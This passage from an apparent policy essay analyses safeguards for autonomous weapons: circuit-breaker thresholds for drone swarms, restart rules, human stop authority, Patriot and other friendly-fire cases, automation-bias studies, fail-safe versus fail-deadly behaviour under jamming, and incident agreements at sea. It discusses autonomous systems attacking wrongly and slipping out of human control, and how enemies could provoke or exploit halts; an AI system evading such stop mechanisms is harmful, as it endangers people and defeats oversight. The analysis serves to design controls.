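The breaker waits for a third attack so that isolated errors don't trip it. At the error rate assumed earlier, the 20 drones make one wrong attack every five days even when they have no shared fault. A breaker that tripped at the first unconfirmed attack would therefore halt the force every five days, and its commanders would soon want to switch it off. If the breaker requires three unconfirmed attacks within ten minutes, and the errors are unrelated, coincidence alone would trip it about once in 14,000 years. Three that close together therefore almost certainly have a common cause.

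The same threshold works badly in a battle. Suppose that 60 explosive boats attack, that the drones fire ten missiles a minute at them, and that smoke and jamming leave one in ten of the drones' attacks unconfirmed. The third unconfirmed attack comes after about 30 missiles, and the drones fire five more before the signal to halt reaches them. If each missile has an 80% chance of hitting, the drones have destroyed about 28 boats when the breaker stops them, and the other 32 are still attacking.

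The designer could require three unconfirmed attacks in a row. This rule still stops the original fault after eight attacks, because that fault leaves every attack unconfirmed. Its chance of tripping by mistake over the battle's 60 missiles is about 5%. But it catches a partial fault more slowly. If half of the attacks are unconfirmed, it takes 14 attacks on average to get three in a row, and the halt comes after about 19, compared with about 11 under a simple count of three.

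No single threshold suits both a quiet patrol and a battle, so commanders would need at least two settings and a rule about who may switch between them. Someone would also have to remember to switch back after a battle.

### What stops and who restarts it

A halt should stop new attacks and leave most other functions running. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants surveillance and reconnaissance to continue so that commanders can see what is happening during the pause. Traders could likewise keep changing their orders during the five-second pause in 2010. A halted drone should also keep moving, preferably away from the rival's forces. If it circles over a warship with its missiles still loaded, the crew can't know that it won't fire.

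Halting a drone does not stop missiles it has already fired unless the drone can redirect them or make them self-destruct.

A halt needs a narrow exception for self-defence. A rule that let a halted boat defend itself against any attack would not have prevented the sinking in the strait, where A's boat sank B's because its software mistook a swerve for an attack run. A better exception would specify a kind of object, such as a small missile on a collision course, and would not depend on judging the rival's intentions. Speed alone would be a poor test, since airliners are also fast. This exception would let the boats shoot down incoming missiles during a halt without letting them fire at the ship that launched them.

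Stock exchanges restart on a timer after their shorter halts. That is risky for weapons, because 15 minutes of waiting does nothing to repair software. If someone restarts the 20 drones with the fault still present, they will make about eight more wrong attacks before the breaker trips again, and after ten such mistakes it will have prevented nothing. A cautious set of restart rules might be:

1. An officer outside the unit that was operating the drones decides whether to restart them.
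2. The officer first compares identifications from every available sensor and confirms what the drones hit.
3. A few drones restart first, and a person approves each of their attacks.
4. If the breaker trips again on the same mission, all of the drones return to base.

The second step is roughly like the auction that exchanges hold before they reopen a stock, in which they gather everyone's orders before any trade takes place. The fourth resembles the rule that ends trading for the day after a 20% fall.

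These rules take time to follow, and in a battle the officer will be under pressure to skip them. The rules also need practice. US exchanges test their market-wide breaker four times a year, but they discovered only in 2019, three decades after market-wide breakers were introduced, that they had different plans for the morning after a full-day closure. They found this while preparing their first test of how to reopen after one.

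### When only one side halts

A stock exchange halts every trader at once, but in a war each side controls only its own circuit breaker, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges. A commander who installs one therefore agrees to stop even if the enemy carries on.

Even if only one side halts, the exchange can still end, because the other side has no new attacks to answer. Suppose two of the drones' eight wrong attacks hit a rival whose forces answer each attack with an average of 1.2 of their own. The rival attacks two or three times, the halted drones don't answer, and the shooting stops. But it continues if the rival's weapons treat every drone of that type as hostile from then on, as B's boats did in the strait.

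A side that uses a breaker alone is therefore betting on its rival's rules of engagement. The risk looks reasonable on a peacetime patrol, because the worst likely loss is some unmanned boats. When the boats are protecting a crewed ship, or are the only defence against an attack already under way, the same breaker could lead to many deaths.

#### Provoked halts

An enemy that knows what trips the breaker can trip it deliberately. It might send three decoys that look like warships to the drones' cameras but not to their other sensors. The drones attack all three, the breaker trips after the third unconfirmed attack, and half a minute later the enemy begins its real assault against 20 drones that can't shoot.

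Research on markets suggests two further ways for a breaker to backfire. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models investors who sell early for fear that others will sell first. It finds that an overly tight breaker can encourage this by limiting what early sellers could lose. Similarly, a rival who knows that A's drones stop after about eight attacks knows roughly how much damage a provocation could bring, and may be more willing to risk one. A commander who expects the breaker to disarm the drones soon also has a reason to order an attack while they still work, just as investors in Shanghai sold before the market could close.

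Secrecy makes both tactics harder. Sifat and Mohamad describe a market model in which the regulator adds randomness to its halts so that traders can't plan around them. A navy could set each mission's threshold at random from two to five. But a secret threshold does little to reassure the rival, who may be able to work out the range after watching the drones through several incidents.

#### Partial halts and human approval

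Some of these drawbacks shrink if the breaker stops less. It could halt only the drones in one area, or forbid attacks on crewed ships while still allowing attacks on small unmanned boats. Partial halts leave some defence in place, but they may not stop every wrong attack. If the breaker halts ten of the 20 faulty drones, the rest go on making five wrong attacks a minute. Fighting can also move to whatever the halt doesn't cover. Subrahmanyam's model predicts something similar for markets, with traders switching from the main exchange to a smaller one.

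I think the most useful reply is to fall back to human approval. When the breaker trips, the drones can still attack, but a person has to approve each shot. If one operator needs 30 seconds for each approval, the force can make two attacks a minute instead of ten. Even an operator who approved every request without looking would limit the total to about 22 attacks in the first eight minutes, compared with 80, and one who checked properly should do much better. An enemy who provoked this kind of halt would slow the force but not leave it defenceless. Defense One published a version of this idea in 2015 under the name "human firewalls", meaning people whose involvement would limit the damage from hacking and false signals.

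The fallback works only while the operator can reach the drones. An enemy who can both provoke a halt and jam the radio link benefits fully from the halt, unless the designers have decided in advance what a drone should do when it needs approval but can't contact the operator.

#### Reciprocal pauses

If both sides' weapons paused at the same time, neither side would be left exposed to attack by the other. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties requiring a common circuit breaker in all military AI systems, and cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for such cooperation. But that organisation inspects chemicals and factories, whereas circuit breaker inspectors would have to check software that both sides keep secret and can change quickly.

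The two sides would also have to agree on when the breaker had tripped. In the strait, the two navies logged different accounts of who started the fight, so any trip condition that depended on that would have produced two different results. A missile launch within an agreed area would be a better shared condition, because both navies' radars can usually detect it and neither navy has to explain it. Each navy would then need a way to verify that the other had stopped, and the officers would need a communications line to arrange this.

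A pause can also reward whoever shot first. If it began just after the surprise salvo described earlier, the attacker would be ahead by eight ships to six, and the defender would be foolish to honour the pause. The Center's paper recognises that aggressors might achieve their aims without triggering a pause, and suggests letting defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders may suffer short-term tactical defeats so that a wider war can be prevented. That may be fair when the defender loses a patrol boat, but it is much harder to accept when the defender loses four warships.

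Reciprocal pauses therefore suit small incidents between governments that both want to avoid war. A one-sided halt also does the least harm to the side that halts in such incidents, so a navy could start with its own circuit breaker and later propose that its rival adopt a matching one.

### Breakers on existing weapons

Simple breakers for single weapons have existed for decades. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. Later American torpedoes had a device that shut them down if they turned back towards the submarine that had fired them. The trip condition is a departure from the planned path, the fourth kind in the table above, and the device works without a radio link or outside confirmation. The Navy's drone boats that went idle off California in 2025 also stopped automatically.

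It is unclear whether any fielded weapon has a breaker that counts attacks across a whole force. In 2018 Foreign Policy described battlefields as lacking the fail-safes that stock markets have. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, writing during Trump's second term, still treats the military breaker as something to be designed. The center names no weapon that has one and cites no trial. Armed forces seldom publish the firing logic of their weapons, so one could be in service without outsiders knowing. The center wants the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to start by simulating escalation with and without a breaker.

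## Keeping a person able to stop the weapon, including when communications fail

If a weapon has no automatic circuit breaker, a person has to stop it when it fails. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. An officer in the crew steered it using infrared video from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer turned the weapon into an empty field. Scharre cites the case as an example of a person acting as a fail-safe. The weapon was working properly, and without the officer it would probably have hit the church.

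The officer noticed the mistake, understood it, had the authority to abandon the attack, and had a control that still worked. If any one of these conditions is missing, a person cannot stop the weapon.

### What a human stop needs

Faults get harder to notice the longer nothing goes wrong. At the error rate assumed earlier, the 20 drones attack a wrong target once every five days, so someone supervising them in eight-hour shifts would see an error about once in 15 shifts. Hawley (2017), who worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, concludes in *Patriot Wars* that people are very poor at this kind of watching. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Airports partly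 address this problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners watch. A navy could similarly plant one false target per shift, if the drones could never fire at it.

An operator who notices something odd still has to work out what it means. People lose this skill when a machine does the work for them, and Hawley doubts that simulators restore it, because the extreme situations in which operators need it are the hardest to simulate. Training can also narrow what operators look for. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

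Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, include both information and training in "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners had brought into the debate two years earlier. Under their definition, operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target, weapon and situation to judge whether an attack is lawful, and are properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

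A navy can authorize any supervisor to halt its drones and allow only a senior officer to restart them. But a junior sailor who disarms 20 drones during a real attack may expect to be blamed for the losses, and will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Commanders would have to tolerate some unnecessary halts if they wanted supervisors to act in time when a halt was needed.

Finally, the stop command has to reach the weapon. Scharre notes that today's supervised autonomous weapons are mostly on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where operators have wired connections and can disable the weapon by hand if the software doesn't respond. The operator of a drone 200 kilometres away can't do that and depends on a radio link and on software at both ends. A hack that causes unintended attacks could also block the stop command. A remote stop is therefore safer if it goes to a separate blocking device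 like the one described earlier.

### Two safeguards on one gun

The American C-RAM system, which protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, combines automatic and human safeguards. Its radars detect and track an incoming round. Because friendly aircraft often fly near the bases, the software marks a sector around each aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. If so, the operator presses a button, and the gun aims and fires.

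Software tracks a dozen aircraft more reliably than a person can, but the operator may recognise a situation the programmers never considered. Requiring the operator to approve each shot also prevents one mistaken shot from automatically leading to another.

The two safeguards help only to the extent that they are independent. An operator with a camera, or a telephone line to the control tower, can catch an error in the radar picture. An operator who sees only the software's display will probably make the same mistake as the software. The Army designed C-RAM after 2003, and Scharre suggests that Patriot's record in Iraq explains the double check.

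### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to trust it greatly. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence and urged developers and trainers to be cautious, but they did not change their approach.

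#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered all such missiles worldwide instead of only those known to be a threat from Iraq. The jet's identification transponder did not answer the battery's coded signal, most likely because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted signal because nobody had loaded the codes for it.

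The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly jet heading home. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification of the jet as the flight path changed.

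American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, 2004). I think this makes the case more worrying, since a careful crew would have done the same.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt, but the incident was a small example of an error provoking an attack, in this case between forces on the same side.

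#### The F-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode then could not fire until someone returned its launchers to "ready", which was supposed to give people a second look.

On 2 April, interference between radars probably caused a false ballistic missile track to appear on the operators' screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never settled why it hit the jet, but Hawley thinks that when the missile's seeker switched on, there was no ballistic missile to find and it found the nearby F-18 instead.

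The director either had not known or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Because of a precaution against firing by mistake, the step meant to come before firing would now fire the weapon. The same confusion can arise with newer weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch during a mission between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that its software carries out alone. An operator needs to know at all times which mode the weapon is in, and arming it should never also fire it.

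An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

#### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

During the campaign, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two wrong engagements were 18% of the total, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights.

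Both figures are correct. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare errors account for a large share of the shots. To keep wrong shots to 1% of the total, Patriot could have fired on no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000. Armed patrols in peacetime face an even more lopsided ratio, because nearly everything they meet is harmless.

The board judged that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more control, and improving data sharing so that a battery would no longer be "very much alone".

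#### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units. It barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the troops Patriot was protecting were lucky that Iraq launched no more missiles within its range.

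Later the Army added satellite radios that connect Patriot battalions with higher headquarters, improved the software that identifies aircraft, and put more checks on the decision to fire. It now trains crews on cases like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the system's labels. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

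### Did people keep the errors from multiplying?

Scharre concludes that the people controlling Patriot did not prevent the shootdowns but did keep them from turning into mass friendly fire. He argues that a fully autonomous version could have kept shooting at friendly jets whose transponders had failed.

The record fits this claim but does not prove it. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft after 2 April. But that second loss came ten days after the Tornado was shot down, and the precaution people took in between contributed to it. Errors were also rare enough that an unsupervised Patriot force might not have made many more. The number of wrong identifications that crews caught and declined to fire on would settle the matter, but the Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

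Senior officers, who had days to think about it, finally ordered the shooting to stop. That kind of control works against a fault that occurs once a week, but it would not help with the 20 drones in the earlier example, which run out of missiles in 12 minutes.

Two later incidents make the claim look weaker. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two Navy F/A-18s for cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing at the ship's group. According to Task & Purpose, the ship fired at both jets, destroying one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missing the other. The cruiser's crew tracked a third friendly aircraft but held fire, so they did stop, but only after making the mistake twice. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw the danger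 it was too late to use it. Janes quotes the Navy's finding that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the naval term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is making a mistake.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Accounts of the cause conflict. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) relays a report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three, while New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considers a Kuwaiti Patriot air-defence system more likely. The first account would show that a person can repeat an error as a faulty machine does, and the second would mean that the Patriot's supervisors did not stop it after it hit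 the first or second aircraft.

A human supervisor therefore gives decent protection against an error that recurs over days and much less against one that recurs within minutes.

### Experiments on over-trust

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for uncritical trust in a machine's advice. Some of this trust is a reasonable response to experience. If the drones' software labels 9,999 vessels in 10,000 correctly, an operator who accepts every label will almost always be right.

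In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested more than 500 people in two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images of targets and judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

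These participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, which is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, but this did not protect them from it. However, the images were hard to judge, nobody's life depended on the result, and the participants were not soldiers.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators worse at supervising the weapon.

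Neither study shows how serving officers behave under fire. Professional training could make them more sceptical, but in 2003 the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the machine. The experiments give reason to doubt that an approval button is a safeguard on its own, but they can't be used to estimate how often a trained crew would let a wrong attack through.

### When the link fails

Even an alert and well-trained supervisor cannot stop a weapon if jamming cuts off communication with it. Scharre describes three settings that designers can choose for that case. The table shows what the 20 drones, armed with six missiles each, would do under each setting if the fault and the jamming began together.

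| Setting | What a drone may do without a link | Most wrong attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attack only targets that a person has already approved, and protect itself by non-lethal means such as jamming | None, if the software can still recognise the approved targets | An enemy can disarm the drones by jamming them |
| Fail-dangerous | The same, but with limited force in self-defence | 120, if the fault makes harmless vessels look like attackers | The drones may start a fight while defending themselves |
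| Fail-deadly | Choose and attack new targets | 120 | Nobody can correct a mistake |

The fail-dangerous setting would have allowed the first sinking in the strait, which A's rules treated as self-defence. A cap of one defensive shot per drone would reduce the maximum from 120 to 20.

A fail-safe drone also has to detect that it has lost contact. Usually the operator's station sends a regular signal, and the drone stops attacking when it has received none for a set time. Suppose the fault begins while the link works, and the enemy starts jamming four minutes later, when the drones have made 40 wrong attacks. If they stop after 30 seconds without a signal, they make about five more, bringing the total to 45. With a working link and operators who need eight minutes to stop the drones, the total was 80, so the enemy's jamming would have reduced the harm. Fail-deadly drones would go on to make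 120 wrong attacks.

With a short wait, the drones would also stop attacking when hills, weather or faulty aerials briefly interrupted radio. A two-minute wait would let them continue through most brief interruptions, but they would make about 60 wrong attacks in the same failure.

The fail-safe setting weakens a defence most in a real battle. If 60 explosive boats attack under cover of jamming, the drones can fire only at boats a person has already approved as targets, and all 60 may get through. If the drones could use their missiles, they would let through two or three. A commander who expects heavy jamming will find this hard to accept, especially if the drones are protecting a crewed ship.

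Even a drone with a fail-safe may still attack targets on its approved list after political leaders have agreed a ceasefire, because nobody can call it back once it loses contact. CNAS compares this with the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American armies fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. An expiry time on each approval would shorten the time in which a drone could keep attacking. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, already bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from attacking unapproved targets if the craft lose contact, but a weapon approved as autonomous can have a looser setting.

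Scharre argues that militaries will not often lose all communications. Jam-resistant radios still work over short distances at low data rates, so a person in a nearby aircraft or ship could approve targets for drones further forward. Sending a still picture and a yes-or-no reply takes far less bandwidth than live video.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why designers keep moving towards autonomy anyway. Jamming often breaks a pilot's video link to an FPV drone during the last few hundred metres of its flight. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that software that steers the drone without a link raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. To get 100 hits, an army needs about 670 drones at a 15% hit rate but only about 130 at 75%.

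So an army that refused any autonomy after losing contact would need roughly five times as many drones, and the pilots to fly them. In most of the drones with this autonomy, the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, so they still meet Scharre's definition of fail-safe, much as a homing missile does. Since most of the gain comes without letting the weapon choose its own targets, it is not yet an argument for fail-deadly weapons.

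Both armies also counter jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre that unreels as it flies. A radio jammer can't affect the fibre link, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly only as far as the fibre reaches.

The pressure to go further comes from targets that no communications link can reach. A drone that has to search for a target deep behind the front can't receive human approval for a strike. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 was of this kind. A fail-safe rule would have limited it to a target its operators had found and chosen before launch.

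### What governments have promised

One of the five principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The draft by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, also mentioned "human or automated" deactivation and named escalatory behaviour as a reason for it. The Pentagon dropped both phrases, but the final wording does not exclude either.

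The United States sought a similar commitment from other countries in February 2023 with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, says endorsing states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. They should also train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to guard against automation bias. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

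The American commitment has since become less clear. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first and promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". Weapon designers must follow the 2020 principles under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the update ordered in June may change that. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a new set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

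Neither the 2020 principle nor the declaration sets a time within which a person must be able to stop a weapon, or specifies what the weapon should do if communications fail. A state could build a drone that obeys a halt command while the link works but continues its attack if the link fails, and claim with some justification to have kept both commitments.

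## Agreeing rules for unmanned forces that meet at sea and in the air

A navy can see how close a rival's drones come, how fast and from which direction, but it cannot inspect the software and radios behind a promise that they will obey a halt command. The best documented agreement between adversaries on such visible conduct is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972.

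### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships bumped each other, and pilots flew low and close past the other side's ships. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea on another pass, killing its entire crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970.

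The Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules, and Pedrozo goes through them article by article. The main ones are:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions.
- A ship that is watching another keeps far enough away not to endanger it or get in its way.
- Ships leave room for formations, and for vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
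- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards a passing ship, lights up its bridge or performs aerobatics above it.
- Captains use recognised signals when they manoeuvre near each other.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

During the first year, the two navies added their own signals so that captains could tell each other what they intended to do, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In 1973, the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

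The agreement has no inspectors and no penalties. A navy with an objection complains through the naval attachés, and once a year delegations led by naval officers meet to review the year's incidents. The meetings stayed out of the newspapers, which made it easier to concede a point. At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

The reviews continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea and complained of six violations in eight days. After two more, the Navy's senior admiral considered postponing the annual review in protest. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim the Americans had broken the agreement, and that the review was the place to complain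 about violations. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual sightseeing (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. According to the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the Americans protested under the agreement, telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. The Soviets also complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

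### How many incidents the agreement prevented

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In the autumn of 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

The agreement can't account for the whole fall. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents dropped markedly in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement was in force, then rose again from 1970. If the 100 comes from an unusually bad year, some of the decline would have happened anyway. The two governments' reasons for signing were also reasons to behave better without an agreement: they had come to fear escalation, each now had spy ships that the other could harass, and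 relations were improving.

The incident counts are uncertain. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book on the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The book goes up to 2016, so that is about seven a year. At 40 a year, the total would have reached 300 before 1980. Either incidents kept falling or the two sources count different things.

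I put more weight on the individual complaints. When one navy objects to a particular practice and the practice stops, the agreement probably contributed. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the navy-to-navy channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. However, many of the people who vouch for this took part in the meetings, and the Soviet Navy had its own reason to keep them going, since no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart. Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement left the tension in place and changed only the form of the confrontation. That may be true, but agreements of this kind are meant to make confrontation less dangerous.

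During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that Soviet naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to operate close to American ships far from home. A government that doesn't fully trust the software in its autonomous weapons has the same reason to want rules.

The agreement covered only the high seas and did not settle where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. Each government thought the law supported its position. They resolved the dispute the following year by issuing a joint statement on what the law of passage meant.

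### The United States and China

The United States and China have a similar unresolved dispute over intelligence gathering in exclusive economic zones (EEZs), which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a state's coast. Under the law of the sea, the coastal state controls fishing and minerals in its EEZ. The United States holds that foreign navies may still gather intelligence there, but China disagrees.

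The US and Chinese defence ministries have agreed many rules for encounters between their forces. A 1998 accord set up regular consultations. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the US and China, reaffirmed a voluntary code of signals for chance encounters, known as CUES. That November, a US-China memorandum added rules for ships, including a ban on simulated attacks with guns or radar, and in 2015 the two ministries added rules for aircraft.

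Dangerous encounters continued anyway. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot was lost. In 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and two stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

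Redden and Saunders conclude that the rules at sea are adequate and that China sometimes chooses to break them. Harassment puts pressure on the United States to stop its surveillance by making it riskier, and no rule about safe distances will satisfy a government that wants the other ship to feel unsafe. Chinese officers also think the danger of escalation is manageable, and one told American counterparts that China cares about its people's safety but cares more about national security.

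A new agreement could also fix other weaknesses. Only one of the five vessels around the *Impeccable* belonged to the Chinese navy, and Pedrozo notes that an agreement between navies would not bind fishery patrols, trawlers or cargo ships. A government could easily exploit the same gap by registering unmanned boats to a fisheries agency or a contractor. An agreement should therefore apply to every armed unmanned vessel under a state's direction, whoever owns it.

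Political disputes also interrupt the consultations. China has repeatedly suspended military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The United States once delayed a review with the Soviet Union by six months after the killing of an American officer in East Germany, but the two sides still met that year. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that an agreement signed for the two heads of government might be harder to suspend than one between defence ministries. It also regrets that China and the United States now publicise each other's bad flying, because admirals embarrassed online are unlikely to admit mistakes in private.

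### A proposal for autonomous systems

In their 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules of conduct for autonomous ships and aircraft, and provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and consultations between militaries. They also considered markings, areas closed to autonomous systems, and a declared policy of firing only when fired upon. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to develop the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a workshop participant's remark that the day's discussion had probably exceeded all previous thinking on the subject.

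A new text is needed because the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew. Read literally, it does not protect drones or unmanned boats.

Horowitz and Scharre want rules that are as self-enforcing as possible, so that a state harms itself by breaking them. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender works this way, because an army that ignores it will face enemies who fight to the death.

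#### What happened to prize law

The other proposed model is prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century onwards to govern attacks on shipping in wartime. A captain weeks from home could not ask for instructions, so the rules specified in advance which ships he could attack, how ships should identify themselves, how much force was allowed, and what should happen to the cargo and crew.

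The submarine broke this system in the First World War. Before sinking a merchant ship, an attacker was supposed to stop it, search it and see its crew to safety. A cruiser could do that at little risk, but a submarine had to surface, where even a small gun could sink it, and it had no room for prisoners. Britain made following these rules even more dangerous by arming merchant ships and disguising some warships as merchant vessels. Germany abandoned the rules in February 1917. The naval powers reaffirmed them for submarines in the 1930s, but in December 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

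Prize law lasted for centuries while it was easy to obey, but collapsed when obeying it meant giving up a weapon's main advantage. The main advantages of autonomous weapons are speed and the ability to work without a radio link. A rule requiring human approval for every shot from an unmanned boat, even under jamming in wartime, would be as hard to keep as the rule that submarines surface before attacking merchant ships. But a navy gives up very little by keeping its boats a kilometre away from a rival's patrol in peacetime.

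#### Distances that software can follow

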